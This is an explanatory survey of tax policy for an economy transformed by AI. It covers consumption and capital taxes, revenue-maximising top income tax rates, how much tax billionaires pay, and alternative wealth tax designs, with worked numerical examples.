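Korinek and Lockwood also prove that in their model a government can always improve on a tax on the normal return by abolishing it, raising the consumption tax, and cutting the wage tax enough to keep the reward for working, (1 − τ_L)/(1 + τ_C), unchanged. For example, a country with a 30% wage tax and a 10% consumption tax could cut the wage tax to 23.6% and raise the consumption tax to 20%. Revenue stays the same, saving is no longer penalised, and nobody is worse off.

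The proof holds only if everyone responds to returns in the same way, keeps the same relative earning power for life and can borrow freely. People who cannot save gain nothing when the tax on returns is removed, but they may bear part of the cost of replacing it. In practice, the swap would probably make some people worse off, even if it made the economy larger.

Korinek and Lockwood then remove labour from their model, so that output depends only on the amount of capital. People now differ only in what they own. A very high consumption tax can make living standards nearly equal without reducing investment, if the government shares out the revenue equally. At a rate of 900%, a dollar buys ten cents' worth of goods, and most people's spending power comes from the government's payment.

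No real government could collect such a tax, because long before that point buyers would turn to the black market, evade the tax or make things at home. If such problems cap the consumption tax, the best policy in the model is to set it at the cap and add a tax on capital income. The first points of a new tax do little harm because the harm from distortion grows roughly with the square of the rate. Raising the rate from 20% to 22% does about 21 times as much harm as raising it from zero to 2%, while the gain from redistribution is large from the start. The best rate on capital income is higher if the tax office can't separate normal returns from rents, because the part of the tax that falls on rents does no harm.

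The government could also vary the consumption tax rate by product. A uniform tax makes a dishwasher more expensive but leaves washing up by hand untaxed, so it encourages people to spend too much time on chores. Higher rates on goods used in time-consuming activities would offset some of this. Most economists today think the gain isn't worth the complexity, but Korinek and Lockwood expect the gain to grow if consumption taxes rise and concern about discouraging work fades.

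### Fortunes that compound without limit

While these models put equal living standards first, *Capital in the 22nd Century*, by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, focuses on who owns the capital. Trammell and Patel start from the French economist Thomas Piketty's claim that the rich tend to pull away from everyone else because they save more and earn higher returns. They think Piketty was wrong about the past, when the return on capital fell and wages rose as capital accumulated, because a third hammer is of little use to a worker with two hands. Once machines can do all the work, a shortage of workers no longer lowers the return on capital, and nothing reliably corrects the trend toward inequality.

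Small differences in returns then compound into large differences in wealth. If two families with equal fortunes spend nothing, and one earns 8% a year while the other earns 5%, the first is four times as rich after 50 years and 17 times as rich after 100. Access to high returns is already unequal. The richest 1% of American households own 54% of household-held public shares, and the bottom half own 1%. Private companies, which small investors mostly can't buy into, held 8% of US corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now. About a quarter of Americans have no net wealth to compound.

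Trammell and Patel conclude that a steeply progressive tax on capital, applied worldwide because investment can move between countries, would be "essentially the only way" to contain inequality. They accept that it would do more damage than a capital tax does now, since saving drives growth when machines do the work. They particularly favour taxing large inheritances. About half of what people leave behind is money they would have spent had they lived longer, so taxing it should do less to discourage saving.

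In a note added in January 2026, they grant that a flat consumption tax with equal payments to everyone would not distort saving in a fully automated economy. Ownership would still become completely concentrated over time. They also doubt that a progressive consumption tax would work, because the rich could delay spending until a government lowered the rate.

### The replies

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) disputes both the forecast and the remedy. He accepts that easier automation could raise capital's share of income, perhaps to 70% or 80%. The share approaches 100% only if machines replace people perfectly in every task or if capital grows without limit. For capital to keep growing, each additional machine must earn enough to cover its loss of value and the return savers want. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value each year and savers want a 3% return,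 each new machine must earn 33% of its value a year, however many machines already exist.

Recent chip prices cast some doubt on that 30%. Patel pointed out in a June 2026 interview that Nvidia's H100, an AI chip, cost more to rent than it had three years earlier, although much better chips had come out since. A shortage could explain this, so it is weak evidence about the long run. The difference between 80% and 100% matters less for tax policy than for the theory, because a government that relies on taxing wages would be in serious trouble at either level.

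Albrecht's objection to the remedy is stronger. If savers insist on a 4% return after tax, however much they have saved, then with a 50% tax on returns a machine has to earn 8% before anyone will pay for it. Machines that would earn between 4% and 8% don't get built. Workers have less equipment and their wages fall, while owners still receive their 4%. A worldwide agreement would stop investors from moving their money abroad, but they could still save less.

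The size of the loss follows from his assumptions. In a hypothetical economy, firms pay $60 in wages and $40 for the use of capital, and a small tax raises the cost of capital by 5%, or $2. Competition stops firms from absorbing the cost, so wages fall by about $2, or 3.3%, and the tax raises slightly less than $2. If AI had already raised capital's income to $80 and cut wages to $20, the same tax would lower wages by about $4, or 20%, and again raise slightly less than the workers lost. Even if the government gave workers all the revenue, their income would be slightly lower than without the tax.

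That conclusion holds only if savers refuse to accept any lower return. Owners of rents and existing machines can't escape the tax in this way. In the forecasts described earlier, Dynan and colleagues assumed that half of AI income would be rents and profits from existing assets. A tax on capital could therefore help workers for years, and the gain would last longest where rents are large. Where machines have replaced workers completely, there are no wages left to reduce, and the harm from the tax is slower growth.

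The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes the related point in *Dos Capital* that transfers can raise workers' living standards whatever happens to their wages. He agrees that inequality would grow without bound if every premise in Trammell and Patel's essay held, but he doubts the premises. For them to hold, people, not AI systems, would have to keep owning the capital, courts would have to protect property on any scale, and governments would have to remain able to collect taxes. If AI systems could own property and invested better than people, they would end up with nearly everything, and a tax on human consumption would not cover what they used for themselves.

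Mowshowitz also denies that unequal wealth is a problem in itself. If, hypothetically, output per person rose twentyfold from $90,000 to $1.8 million, a tax of 2% of output would pay everyone $36,000 a year. He does recognise the danger that wealth turns into political power. Trammell and Patel share that concern, and want capital widely owned partly to spread power.

### Living standards or ownership

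The choice of tax depends on the aim, as the example of a single fortune shows. An owner has $1 billion, earns 8% a year and spends nothing. Untaxed, the fortune is $1 billion × 1.08^50 after 50 years. Under a 2% wealth tax, collected at the end of each year, it grows by a factor of 1.08 × 0.98, or 1.0584, a year. The last column of the table instead assumes that the owner spends everything in the fiftieth year.

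| Tax | Fortune after 50 years | Tax paid by then | Goods it would buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $46.9 billion | none | $46.9 billion |
| 2% yearly wealth tax | $17.1 billion | $5.9 billion | $17.1 billion |
| 50% consumption tax | $46.9 billion | none | $31.3 billion |

The consumption tax leaves the owner's shares intact but cuts what the owner can buy with them by a third. If the aim is to equalise living standards, this may be enough, because an owner who never spends lives no better than anyone else and the money stays invested. But the owner keeps the votes attached to the shares, so the tax does nothing about control of companies.

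Even with the wealth tax, the fortune might grow faster than the economy. If the economy grew by 5% a year, the owner's share of it would quadruple over 50 years without the tax and rise by half with the tax. To hold the share steady, the yearly tax rate would have to be 1 − (1 + g)/(1 + r), where g is the economy's growth rate and r is the return on the fortune. That is 2.8% here, or 6.3% for an owner who earns 12%.

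Unlike a flat capital income tax, a wealth tax also takes a larger share of low returns than of high ones. The 2% wealth tax takes 27% of an 8% return but 52% of a 4% return. In the model of Guvenen, Kambourov and colleagues (2023), replacing a capital income tax with a wealth tax that raises the same revenue makes people substantially better off on average. The best wealth tax in the model is positive, while the best capital income tax is a subsidy. A flat wealth tax still suits Trammell and Patel's purpose poorly, because it takes the smallest share of income from the owners whose fortunes grow fastest. They would need a rate that rises with the size of the fortune.

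Political power might be easier to tax when people use it. In a VoxEU column based on *Capital Taxation in the 21st Century* (2015), Alan Auerbach and Kevin Hassett suggested that a consumption tax could count political donations as consumption. The tax would then apply both when a donor gave the money and when the campaign spent it, whereas a wealth tax takes the same amount however the owner uses the money. But a consumption tax wouldn't reach the influence an owner gets from buying a newspaper or keeping control of an AI company, because those are investments.

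Governments can also decide how to raise money separately from how to share it out. In the June 2026 interview, Trammell raised the possibility of using a broad tax, such as one on consumption, to buy company shares and give them to everyone. Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind, sees a political advantage in shares, because people who live on a government payment depend on whoever holds office. He also thinks it would be hard to choose which companies to buy before anyone knows which will succeed. Under a consumption tax, an owner who never spends would pay nothing towards the shares, and ownership would stay widely spread only if most people kept theirs.

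## Setting the tax rate on the highest earners

Most rich countries already have an income tax whose rate rises with income, so raising its top rate is one of the quickest ways to collect more from people with high incomes. The tax applies to salaries, business profits and interest, but it collects little from billionaires who report little income. Taxpayers report less income when the rate goes up, and beyond some point a higher rate brings in less money. Economists call the graph of revenue against the tax rate a *Laffer curve*, and its peak is at the revenue-maximising rate.

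### Finding the peak

Suppose people who earn more than $400,000 make $1.2 million on average, roughly as the top 1% of Americans did in 2007. The government raises the tax rate on income above $400,000 from 50% to 51%. On average, each person has $800,000 above the threshold, so the government expects another $8,000 from each. But they now keep 49 cents of each additional dollar instead of 50, a drop of 2%. If the elasticity of their reported income is 0.25, they report 0.5% less, or $6,000 each, and the government loses about half of that in tax. It therefore gains about $5,000 per person instead of $8,000, losing about 37 cents of each dollar it expected because people report less income.

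Saez, Slemrod and Giertz (2009), in *The Elasticity of Taxable Income with Respect to Marginal Tax Rates*, derive the loss for any top rate τ and elasticity e:

share of the expected revenue lost = e × a × τ / (1 − τ)

Here *a* is the average income of people in the top bracket divided by the amount by which that average exceeds the threshold. In the example, *a* is 1.2/0.8, or 1.5. When *a* is larger, fewer people have incomes far above the threshold. Raising the top rate then brings in little, because the extra tax applies only to income above the threshold, while people cut back in proportion to their whole income.

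Top incomes closely follow a *Pareto distribution*, in which the average income above any threshold is a fixed multiple of that threshold. When *a* is 1.5, the multiple is three, so people who earn over $1 million average $3 million, and people who earn over $10 million average $30 million. *a* therefore hardly depends on where the top bracket starts. Saez and colleagues estimate that *a* is about 1.6 in the United States for any threshold above $300,000.

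Revenue peaks when the loss equals the whole expected gain. Setting the expression above to one and solving for the rate gives:

revenue-maximising top rate = 1 / (1 + a × e)

With *a* at 1.5, revenue peaks at a tax rate of 73% for an elasticity of 0.25, 57% for 0.5 and 40% for 1. If the elasticity were 1 and the rate were already 50%, the government would lose $1.50 from lower taxable income for every dollar that a further rise would bring in if incomes stayed the same, so it could raise money by cutting the rate.

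A tax rate above the revenue peak makes no sense, since lowering it would leave both taxpayers and the government with more money. The peak itself is the best rate only if society places no value on an extra dollar for a top earner. If society values that dollar at a fraction *g* of a dollar of revenue, the best rate is (1 − g)/(1 − g + a × e). *The Sufficient Statistic Approach* (Badel and Huggett, 2016) presents this formula alongside the usual one. Valuing the dollar at 25 cents lowers the best rate from 73% to 67%. The cost to taxpayers matters because it exceeds what the government receives. In an example from Saez and colleagues, with an elasticity of 0.5 and a 35% rate, raising one more dollar costs top earners $1.76.

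### What goes into the elasticity

High earners can respond to a higher tax rate by working less, changing when they receive income, evading tax or moving away. They can also take part of their pay as benefits, claim more deductions or run their income through a company, and the elasticity of top incomes covers all these responses. Saez and colleagues report that the working hours of men of prime working age respond very little to tax, while the timing and legal form of income respond a great deal. In 1986, American investors rushed to sell assets before a higher tax on capital gains took effect in 1987. The same reform cut the top personal rate below the corporate rate, and more business activity moved into firms whose owners pay personal tax on the profits.

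The simple formula overstates the loss from such responses, because some of the missing income turns up in another year or under another tax. If a fraction *s* of it reappears and is taxed at rate *t*, the revenue-maximising rate becomes (1 + a × e × s × t)/(1 + a × e). If the elasticity is 0.5 and half of the missing income reappears as company profit taxed at 21%, that rate is 62% instead of 57%.

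The elasticity also depends partly on tax law. Jonathan Gruber and Emmanuel Saez estimated in 2002 that the elasticity for high-income Americans was 0.57 for taxable income but only 0.17 for income before deductions. With these figures, the formula gives revenue-maximizing rates of 54% and 80%. A government that first removes deductions and other ways to relabel income can therefore raise the rate further before revenue falls. It has less influence over career choices, which take years to change and are much harder to measure.

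### Why the estimates differ

The best-known estimate of the revenue-maximizing top rate is 73%, which Diamond and Saez published in 2011 using an *a* of 1.5 and an elasticity of 0.25. It covers every tax on an additional dollar of earnings, including state and payroll taxes. In *Laffer Curves Are Flat*, Moore, Pecoraro and Splinter (2026) put the comparable US rate today at roughly 50% and consider an elasticity of 0.25 too low. A mid-range elasticity of 0.4 would put the revenue-maximizing rate at 63%, and one long-run estimate of 0.77 for the top 1% would put it at 46%.

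Badel and Huggett object to the formula itself, because it leaves out taxes that the top rate affects indirectly. A junior lawyer pays no tax at the top rate, but that rate reduces what she will gain from years of training to become a partner. If she trains less, she pays less tax even while she is below the threshold. Top earners also pay other taxes, such as those on their spending. The corrected formula is:

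revenue-maximising top rate = (1 − a₂e₂ − a₃e₃) / (1 + a₁e₁)

The term a₁e₁ is the earlier a × e. The elasticity e₂ is the percentage change in taxes paid by people below the threshold when top earners keep 1% more of each additional dollar, and a₂ is the size of those taxes relative to the income in the top bracket. The terms a₃ and e₃ are defined the same way for the other taxes that top earners pay.

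*Taxing Top Earners* (Badel, Huggett and Luo, 2017) quantifies this with a model in which people choose how much time to spend learning. Taxes from everyone below the top 1% come to 4.5 times the income in the top bracket, so an elasticity of only 0.04 subtracts 0.18 from the formula's numerator. Other taxes on top earners subtract another 0.09. The paper also sets a₁ at 1.7, because it excludes capital gains and dividends taxed at lower rates. In the model, revenue peaks at a top rate of 49%, or 59% when skills are held fixed.

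Evidence on how much people's skills respond to taxes is limited. Badel and colleagues find that both new elasticities are positive, but they rely on national totals over a period when much besides tax rates changed. Studies of individual tax reforms may not settle the question either. In a 2015 version of their paper, Badel and Huggett applied the standard methods to data from a simulated economy and found that these methods underestimate the elasticity when skills respond to taxes.

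Economists also disagree about whether top earners make everyone else richer or poorer. *Taxing Top Incomes in a World of Ideas* (Jones, 2022) studies entrepreneurs whose ideas raise other people's incomes. Governments subsidise formal research, but many useful ideas come from elsewhere. Walmart, for example, reported no research spending in 2018. With an elasticity of 0.2, the usual formula gives a peak of 77%. Jones's model without ideas gives 91%, partly because managers who work less earn more for each unit of effort. Adding ideas to the model lowers the peak to 65%.

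The rate that is best for ordinary workers in that model is far lower, at 9%. Raising the top rate from 50% to 75% would bring in 2.5% of GDP if nobody changed their behavior. But it would halve what entrepreneurs keep of each additional dollar, and GDP would end up about 7% lower. If the government gave all of the 2.5% to the poorer half of the population, the transfer would raise their incomes by 5%, but the fall in GDP would lower them by 7%.

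These results depend on how much ideas matter to output, which economists have not measured precisely. Across the values Jones considers plausible, with the elasticity still at 0.2, the revenue-maximising rate ranges from 84% down to 45%, and the best rate for workers from 57% down to a subsidy of 43%. Jones does not claim to have found the right rate. The evidence on inventors is also mixed. One study he cites found that the most productive inventors respond strongly to tax, while another compared becoming an inventor to buying a lottery ticket, a decision that a tax on the rare jackpot hardly affects.

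Thomas Piketty, Emmanuel Saez and Stefanie Stantcheva argued in 2014 that some high pay has the opposite effect, as Jones notes. A chief executive who bargains for another $1 million may take it from shareholders and staff. A higher tax makes the bargaining less worthwhile, and if she stops, the money stays with them. If, for illustration, bargaining accounts for 0.3 of a total elasticity of 0.5, the best top rate for everyone else is (1 + 1.5 × 0.3)/(1 + 1.5 × 0.5), or 83%, compared with 57% if none of the response were bargaining. Research and engineering probably benefit other people more than some work in finance and law does, but a single top rate has to apply to all of them.

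Moore, Pecoraro and Splinter, economists at the Joint Committee on Taxation, which estimates the effects of tax bills for Congress, use a detailed model of the American economy and tax code instead of a formula. When the top rate rises, their simulated households work and invest less, give more to charity and buy more housing, and business activity moves into corporations. In their model, the top federal rate that raises the most income tax is 47%, ten points above today's. The rate that raises the most from all federal taxes together is 40%, or 39% when state and local taxes are included.

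Moore and colleagues also show why earlier models disagreed. If the top rate applied only to wages, the peak would be 73%, because investment would hardly respond. If it applied to all income, including capital gains, the peak would be 52%. American law falls in between, since it taxes interest and many business profits like wages but taxes capital gains and most dividends at a lower rate.

| Estimate | Revenue-maximising rate | What the rate covers |
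|---|---|---|
| Diamond and Saez | 73% | all taxes on earnings |
| Badel and colleagues, fixed skills | 59% | all taxes on earnings |
| Badel and colleagues, skills respond | 49% | all taxes on earnings |
| Jones, without ideas | 91% | one tax on all top income |
| Jones, with ideas | 65% | one tax on all top income |
| Moore and colleagues, most income tax | 47% | federal income tax only |
| Moore and colleagues, most federal tax | 40% | federal income tax only |

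The last two rows aren't directly comparable with the others. Today's 37% federal rate comes to about 50% once other taxes are added, so a 40% federal rate would mean a combined rate a little above 50%, close to the lower estimate from Badel and colleagues.

### How much higher rates could raise

The top 1% of Americans receive 21% of income and pay 44% of federal income tax, according to the Joint Committee data that Moore and colleagues use. Payroll and sales taxes take a larger share of everyone else's income, so the top 1% pay only 28% of all federal taxes and 26% of all taxes. If top incomes follow a Pareto distribution with *a* between 1.5 and 1.7, the top 0.1% would receive roughly 39% to 46% of the top 1%'s income, or about 8% to 10% of all income.

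A higher top rate taxes only the income above the threshold. Jones calculates that this income could be between 5.5% and 13% of GDP and uses 10%. The table applies the simple formula to that 10%, starting from a combined rate of 50%. It assumes that *a* is 1.5 and that income in the top bracket is proportional to (1 − τ) raised to the power *a* × *e*.

| Elasticity | Revenue-maximising rate | Gain if nobody responded, % of GDP | Gain after responses, % of GDP |
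|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 80% | 3.0 | 1.3 |
| 0.25 | 73% | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| 0.4 | 63% | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 57% | 0.7 | 0.1 |

If the true base is 5.5% of GDP, every gain is about half as large. Even the gain in the first row would cover little more than a third of the 3.5% of output that the government lost in the earlier example of a shift from labour to capital.

Moore and colleagues estimate a long-run gain of about 0.1% of GDP (last row). They describe their Laffer curve as flat because income tax revenue varies by at most 0.5% over a 17-point range of top rates. Raising the rate much further lowers GDP even where revenue hardly changes, by about 2% at a top rate of 70%.

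Their model is an imperfect guide to how much the rich could pay. Its top 1% receive 16% of income instead of the actual 21%, although the share of income going to people in the top bracket is about right. More importantly, they change only the top rate, keeping today's deductions and the lower rates on capital gains and dividends, and they say they did not consider other ways to raise money from high-income households. Their result is strong evidence against relying on the top rate alone, but a reform that also closed loopholes could raise more.

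*The Limits of Taxing the Rich*, from the conservative Manhattan Institute, covers a wider set of taxes. It estimates that raising taxes on corporations and wealthy families towards their revenue-maximising levels would bring in at most 2% of GDP, and probably much less once the combined taxes had slowed the economy. It recommends limiting the increase to 1% of GDP. The formula's more optimistic results for the top rate alone, 0.8% and 1.3% of GDP, are similar in size, so the two sides disagree more about rates than about revenue.

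### How AI could change the answer

All of these estimates describe economies before advanced AI. If AI concentrated income further, *a* would fall, which would raise the peak only slightly. With an elasticity of 0.25, a fall in *a* from 1.5 to 1.3 raises the peak from 73% to 75%. The tax base would change much more. If all incomes followed a Pareto distribution, the same fall would raise the top 1%'s share of income from 22% to 35%, so each point on the top rate would bring in more money.

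Whether an income tax could reach the highest incomes depends on the form those incomes take. In the model in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), transformative AI pushes capital's share of income towards 100%, until the ownership of capital alone determines who is rich. The highest incomes would then be profits, dividends and gains on shares, which owners can often postpone or receive in a form taxed at a lower rate. Unless the rules changed, reported income would respond more strongly to the tax rate, which would lower the top rate that raises the most revenue.

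Other changes could lower the elasticity. If more of top earners' income were rent from data, land or market power, a tax would give them less reason to give up the activity that earns it. If AI systems did most of the inventing, a tax that discouraged human entrepreneurs would do less harm to everyone else than in Jones's model. But if a few founders were responsible for AI systems that benefited the whole economy, his argument for low top rates would become stronger.

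AI could also affect how high a rate the government needs. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models an economy in which AI raises the pay of some workers and replaces others. The tax rate on the winners needed to exactly compensate the losers starts at zero, rises as the losers' wages fall, and eventually declines as AI becomes more productive. To keep the ratio between the two groups' incomes fixed instead, the government has to keep raising the rate. Either plan fails if it requires a rate above the revenue-maximising one. Compensating the losers is most likely to fail midway through the transition, when the required rate is highest.

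## Taxing wealth that never appears as income

Raising the top rate of income tax barely affects the largest fortunes. To tax their growth, a government has to tax the wealth itself, tax gains before the owner sells, or wait to tax them until the owner borrows against the assets or dies.

### How a fortune stays off the tax return

Large shareholders and senior executives of listed American companies must report their holdings and sales to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator. *California Billionaires* (Boll, Saez and Zucman, 2026) uses these filings to track the wealth of four technology founders from 2019 to 2025: Larry Page and Sergey Brin of Alphabet, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Their combined wealth grew by $723 billion, much of it during the AI boom.

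Very little of this became taxable income. Their companies paid out only 3.7% of after-tax profits as dividends. The four sold few shares, so they realised gains of only $11.8 billion, or 1.6% of the growth in their wealth. Their pay, mostly stock options, came to $2.3 billion. They also gave $17.4 billion of shares to foundations and similar funds, and American law lets donors deduct such gifts, within limits, and never pay tax on the gain. In 2019, 2020 and 2023 Page and Brin reported no sales of Alphabet shares, received no dividends and took a salary of $1, on which California charged 13 cents. Each man's share of Alphabet's profits over those three years was about $10 billion.

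Owners of private companies can also keep their taxable income low. Many of these companies are taxed through their owners' own returns, and immediate write-offs for equipment let a profitable business report a loss. An owner who helps run the business can deduct that loss from wages and dividends. Among businesses taxed this way and owned by the 400 richest Americans, those reporting tax losses made 72 cents of profit in their accounts for every dollar of tax loss.

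### What billionaires pay

That figure comes from Balkir, Saez and colleagues (2025), whose *How Much Tax Do US Billionaires Pay?* is the first broad match of the Forbes list of the 400 richest Americans to their tax records. They matched 98% of the list between 2010 and 2020, using each person's name, date of birth and state. They measured *economic income*, which includes the owner's share of company profits whether or not the company pays them out. For listed companies, they multiplied the owner's stake by the profits in the accounts. For private companies, they scaled up what the owner reported, using the ratio of accounting profits to taxable income or dividends in the companies they could trace.

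From 2018 to 2020, the richest 0.0002% of households (367 in total) paid 23.8% of their economic income in tax, compared with 30.2% for the whole population. The table breaks down both rates; components may not sum to the totals because of rounding.

| Tax, % of economic income | Richest 0.0002% | Whole population |
|---|---|---|
| Individual income and payroll taxes | 11.0 | 20.5 |
| Corporate income taxes | 8.9 | 1.7 |
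| Estate and gift taxes | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Property and sales taxes | 3.4 | 7.9 |
| Total | 23.8 | 30.2 |

People with the highest wages paid about 45% in tax. The richest households paid about 30% until the 2017 tax law cut the corporate rate from 35% to 21% and allowed immediate write-offs. Their estimated rate after the law is 23.8%, and other assumptions about private profits and capital gains put it between 21.7% and 26.4%. The choice of income measure matters more. If income is defined as consumption plus the full increase in wealth, the gap between the richest and the whole population disappears, with the richest paying 21.2% over the 2010s and the population 21.5%.

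David Splinter, one of the economists who estimated the flat Laffer curve, puts the rate for the richest at 38%. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes his corrections. He adds 3 points by removing some capital gains that he thinks Balkir and colleagues count twice, once as company profits and again when the owner sells. He adds another 3 for state and local taxes that seem to be missing from federal data. The largest correction, 8 points, concerns families. If Forbes credits a founder with $10 billion of shares but his children own $4 billion of them, the calculation gives him the profits on all $10 billion but counts only the income tax on his own return, so his rate looks too low. Splinter also lowers the estimated rate for the whole population to 25%, by counting benefits as income and subtracting tax credits paid out in cash.

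Balkir and colleagues have a partial answer on double counting. Retained profits explain only 14% of the rise in the prices of the listed companies these people own, so most of their gains are not profits that had already been counted. The family correction is harder for outsiders to judge. The four founders offer a check, because SEC filings record their stakes directly. They paid 19.5% of their economic income in tax, and leaving their realised gains out of income would raise this only to about 21%. At least some of the very richest therefore pay a lower rate than the average American, whichever side's figure for the average is used. But four men with exceptional gains are a poor sample of 367 households. Splinter's own estimate for the top 400 is also below the 45% he finds for the top 0.01% by income, according to Marginal Revolution's *David Splinter on how much tax billionaires pay*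 (2025). He thinks this is unsurprising because the tax system targets income, not wealth.

Two further disputes are about how to count corporate tax and charitable gifts. Balkir and colleagues assign all corporate tax to shareholders, so the owners' rate would be lower if workers bear part of it. Cato instead leaves out both the corporate tax and the company profits it falls on, which raises the rate to about 30% before Splinter's corrections and 41% after them. But this excludes the undistributed profits that the argument is about. The richest also give away about 11% of their economic income each year. Donors, unlike taxpayers, choose where this money goes. If gifts are nonetheless counted as a voluntary tax, the rate rises to 35.2% on Balkir and colleagues' figures. Cato reports 59% on Splinter's, or up to 73% with bequests.

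Official tables cannot settle how heavily the very rich are taxed, because they usually rank people by income and the Joint Committee on Taxation's methods leave out state and local taxes, as the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *The Funny Math of Top U.S. Tax Rates* explains.

### A wealth tax as a tax on returns

As the earlier example of a single fortune showed, a wealth tax takes a larger share of low returns than of high ones. For a yearly tax at rate t on an asset that returns r:

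equivalent income tax rate = t / r

A wealth tax takes a larger share of a low return than of a high one, and income tax is owed on top of it. *Analysis of Wealth Tax Option*, a Tax Policy Center memo (Holtzblatt 2024), gives the example of someone who earns $5 million a year on a $100 million asset and owes $1 million under a 1% tax, which is 20% of the return. If the asset earned 15%, the same tax would take less than 7% of the return. *Failures of Wealth Taxation*, a Cato paper (Michel and Edwards 2026), includes tables in which a 5% tax on an asset that earns 3% takes 167% of the return.

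In 2001 the Netherlands replaced its wealth tax with an income tax on an assumed 4% return from financial assets. At a 30% rate, this is equivalent to a 1.2% wealth tax. In 2021 the Dutch Supreme Court ruled that the tax violated the property rights of investors who earned less than the assumed return, and the government has been redesigning it since.

The four founders' wealth grew 6.5-fold in seven years, or about 31% a year. A 2% annual wealth tax would have taken only 6% to 7% of that return.

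This advantage lasts only while the price is rising. Suppose a company earns $15 a year on $100 of investment. If buyers accept a 5% return, they will pay $300 for it. A 1% tax on that market price is $3, or 20% of the profits, the same as on any ordinary asset. The tax falls to 7% of the profits only if the assessor uses the original $100. A wealth tax therefore misses most of a sudden gain in the year it happens, but it taxes the rent behind that gain in later years if assessors use market prices.

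It would still not stop the largest fortunes from growing faster than average income. Since 1982 the real wealth of the richest 0.0002% of Americans has grown by 6.9% a year, while average family income has grown by 1.3%. By the earlier formula, 1 − (1 + g)/(1 + r), a yearly tax of 5.2% would have made the two grow at the same rate. This figure is rough because some of the growth in wealth came from new fortunes that replaced old ones. Piketty (2025), in *Billionaire Taxation and Wealth Redistribution*, supports a 2% tax on billionaires as a first step but says that it cannot stabilise fortunes that grow by 7% to 9% a year, and that rates of 5% to 10% would only just do so.

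### Five designs and one owner

To compare the designs, take an owner with $10 billion of shares that cost her $2 billion, so $8 billion is unrealised gain. The shares rise by 8% a year. She reports $200 million of income and pays $60 million of tax on it. The numbers are invented, but as a share of wealth, her income and tax are close to the average for the richest 400.

| Tax | What she owes | When assessors value the shares |
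|---|---|---|
| 2% yearly wealth tax | $200 million a year | every year |
| Zucman's 2% minimum | $140 million a year | every year |
| 25% minimum tax with unrealised gains | $1,990 million at the start, then about $190 million a year | every year |
| US estate tax as now paid, single owner | about $680 million at death | once |
| 23.8% tax on borrowing | $24 million for each $100 million borrowed | never |

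Ignoring any exemption, a **yearly wealth tax** applies to the whole fortune. Listed shares, which have a daily price, made up 42% of the richest group's wealth from 2018 to 2020. The rest was mainly private businesses, which rarely change hands. California's proposed billionaire tax would value these businesses at the price investors paid in any funding round of the past two years. Otherwise it would use a formula based on profits and the book value of assets. Funding rounds provide real prices, but those prices can jump. Investors valued the AI company Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026 and at $965 billion in May, so an owner's tax bill could more than double depending on the valuation date.

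An owner with no spare cash has to borrow or sell assets to pay the tax. To raise $200 million after federal tax on the gain, she would need to sell about $247 million of shares, or 2.5% of her holding. If she did that every year for 20 years, she would still have about 60% of her original shares. Founders of private companies have no public market for their shares, so governments often let them pay in instalments, cap their combined income and wealth tax, or exempt business assets altogether. The exemption loses the most revenue, but governments also lose revenue through low valuations, exaggerated debts, trusts and emigration.

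**Zucman's minimum tax** would charge only billionaires who pay less than 2% of their wealth in personal income tax. The economist Gabriel Zucman proposed it in a 2024 report for Brazil's presidency of the G20 group of large economies. Billionaires would pay the difference between 2% of their wealth and the income tax they had paid, so the owner in the example would get credit for her $60 million. The proposal has the same valuation and cash problems as a wealth tax. It also depends on many countries adopting it, because an owner could otherwise move to a country without it.

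The **minimum tax on income including unrealised gains**, proposed in the Biden administration's 2025 budget, would have required households worth more than $100 million to pay at least 25% of their income, counting gains on assets they still held. The first bill would have covered all past gains. In this example it would be 25% of $8.2 billion, less the $60 million already paid, or about $1.99 billion. The owner could pay this sum, about a fifth of the fortune, over nine years at about $221 million a year. Later bills would cover only each year's new gains, and a gain taxed once would not be taxed again at sale. Boll and colleagues calculate that the opening charge would be four times as heavy as California's one-time 5% tax.

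Unlike a wealth tax, this design takes the same share of a 15% return as of a 5% one. It requires records of every asset's original cost as well as its current value. Its weak point is falling prices. If the shares dropped by half after the first bill, $5 billion of the taxed gain would be gone, and a government that treated losses like gains would owe the owner $1.25 billion. After collecting heavily in a boom, a government could face large refunds in a crash, when its other revenue was also falling.

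A **tax at death** needs one valuation and one payment. Heirs can sell shares to pay it without owing income tax on gains made before the death, because US law exempts those gains. In practice the US estate tax collects a small share of the largest fortunes. Balkir and colleagues found that the estates of single people on the Forbes list declared only 39% of the wealth Forbes had estimated. Deductions, mainly for gifts to charity, left 45% of the declared amount taxable, and the tax took 39% of that, or 6.8% of the Forbes estimate. The estates of people who left a spouse paid only 0.8%, because transfers to a spouse are tax-free.

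If a fortune changes hands every 30 years, a 6.8% charge is equivalent to a yearly wealth tax of about 0.23%. A 39% charge on the full value would be equivalent to about 1.6% a year, not far below Zucman's minimum. Closing the gaps in an existing tax could therefore raise much of the money a new one would, but decades later, and owners would keep control of the wealth in the meantime.

A **tax on borrowing** targets owners who live on loans secured by their shares and never sell. It needs no valuation, because a loan has a stated amount, and the borrower has the cash to pay. But there may be little borrowing to tax. The four founders pledged only $3.1 billion of shares as collateral in seven years, and Zuckerberg pledged shares in one of those years. Boll and colleagues estimate that counting this borrowing as income would have raised the founders' individual income tax by about 20%, a minor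 increase because that tax was so small. The filings cover only pledges of company shares, so total borrowing could be higher. A borrower could also take the loan through a company she owns.

### Whether owners save less or only report less

A wealth tax might reduce people's wealth because they save less, or it might reduce only the wealth they declare. The distinction matters because a tax office can act against false declarations. Economists have used changes in the law to study both responses.

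Until 1989 Denmark taxed wealth above roughly the 98th percentile at up to 2.2% a year. It then cut the rate to 1% and doubled the threshold for married couples, and in 1997 it abolished the tax. *Wealth Taxation and Wealth Accumulation* (Jakobsen, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2019) compares couples who no longer owed the tax under the new threshold with single people of similar wealth who still paid. After eight years the couples' taxable wealth was 19% higher than it would otherwise have been. Among the very wealthy, the paper compares people who gained from the cut with people who did not because a ceiling on total personal tax already limited their bills, and finds a difference of 31%. Between a tenth and a fifth of these effects was automatic, since a fortune taxed less grows faster even if its owner changes nothing.

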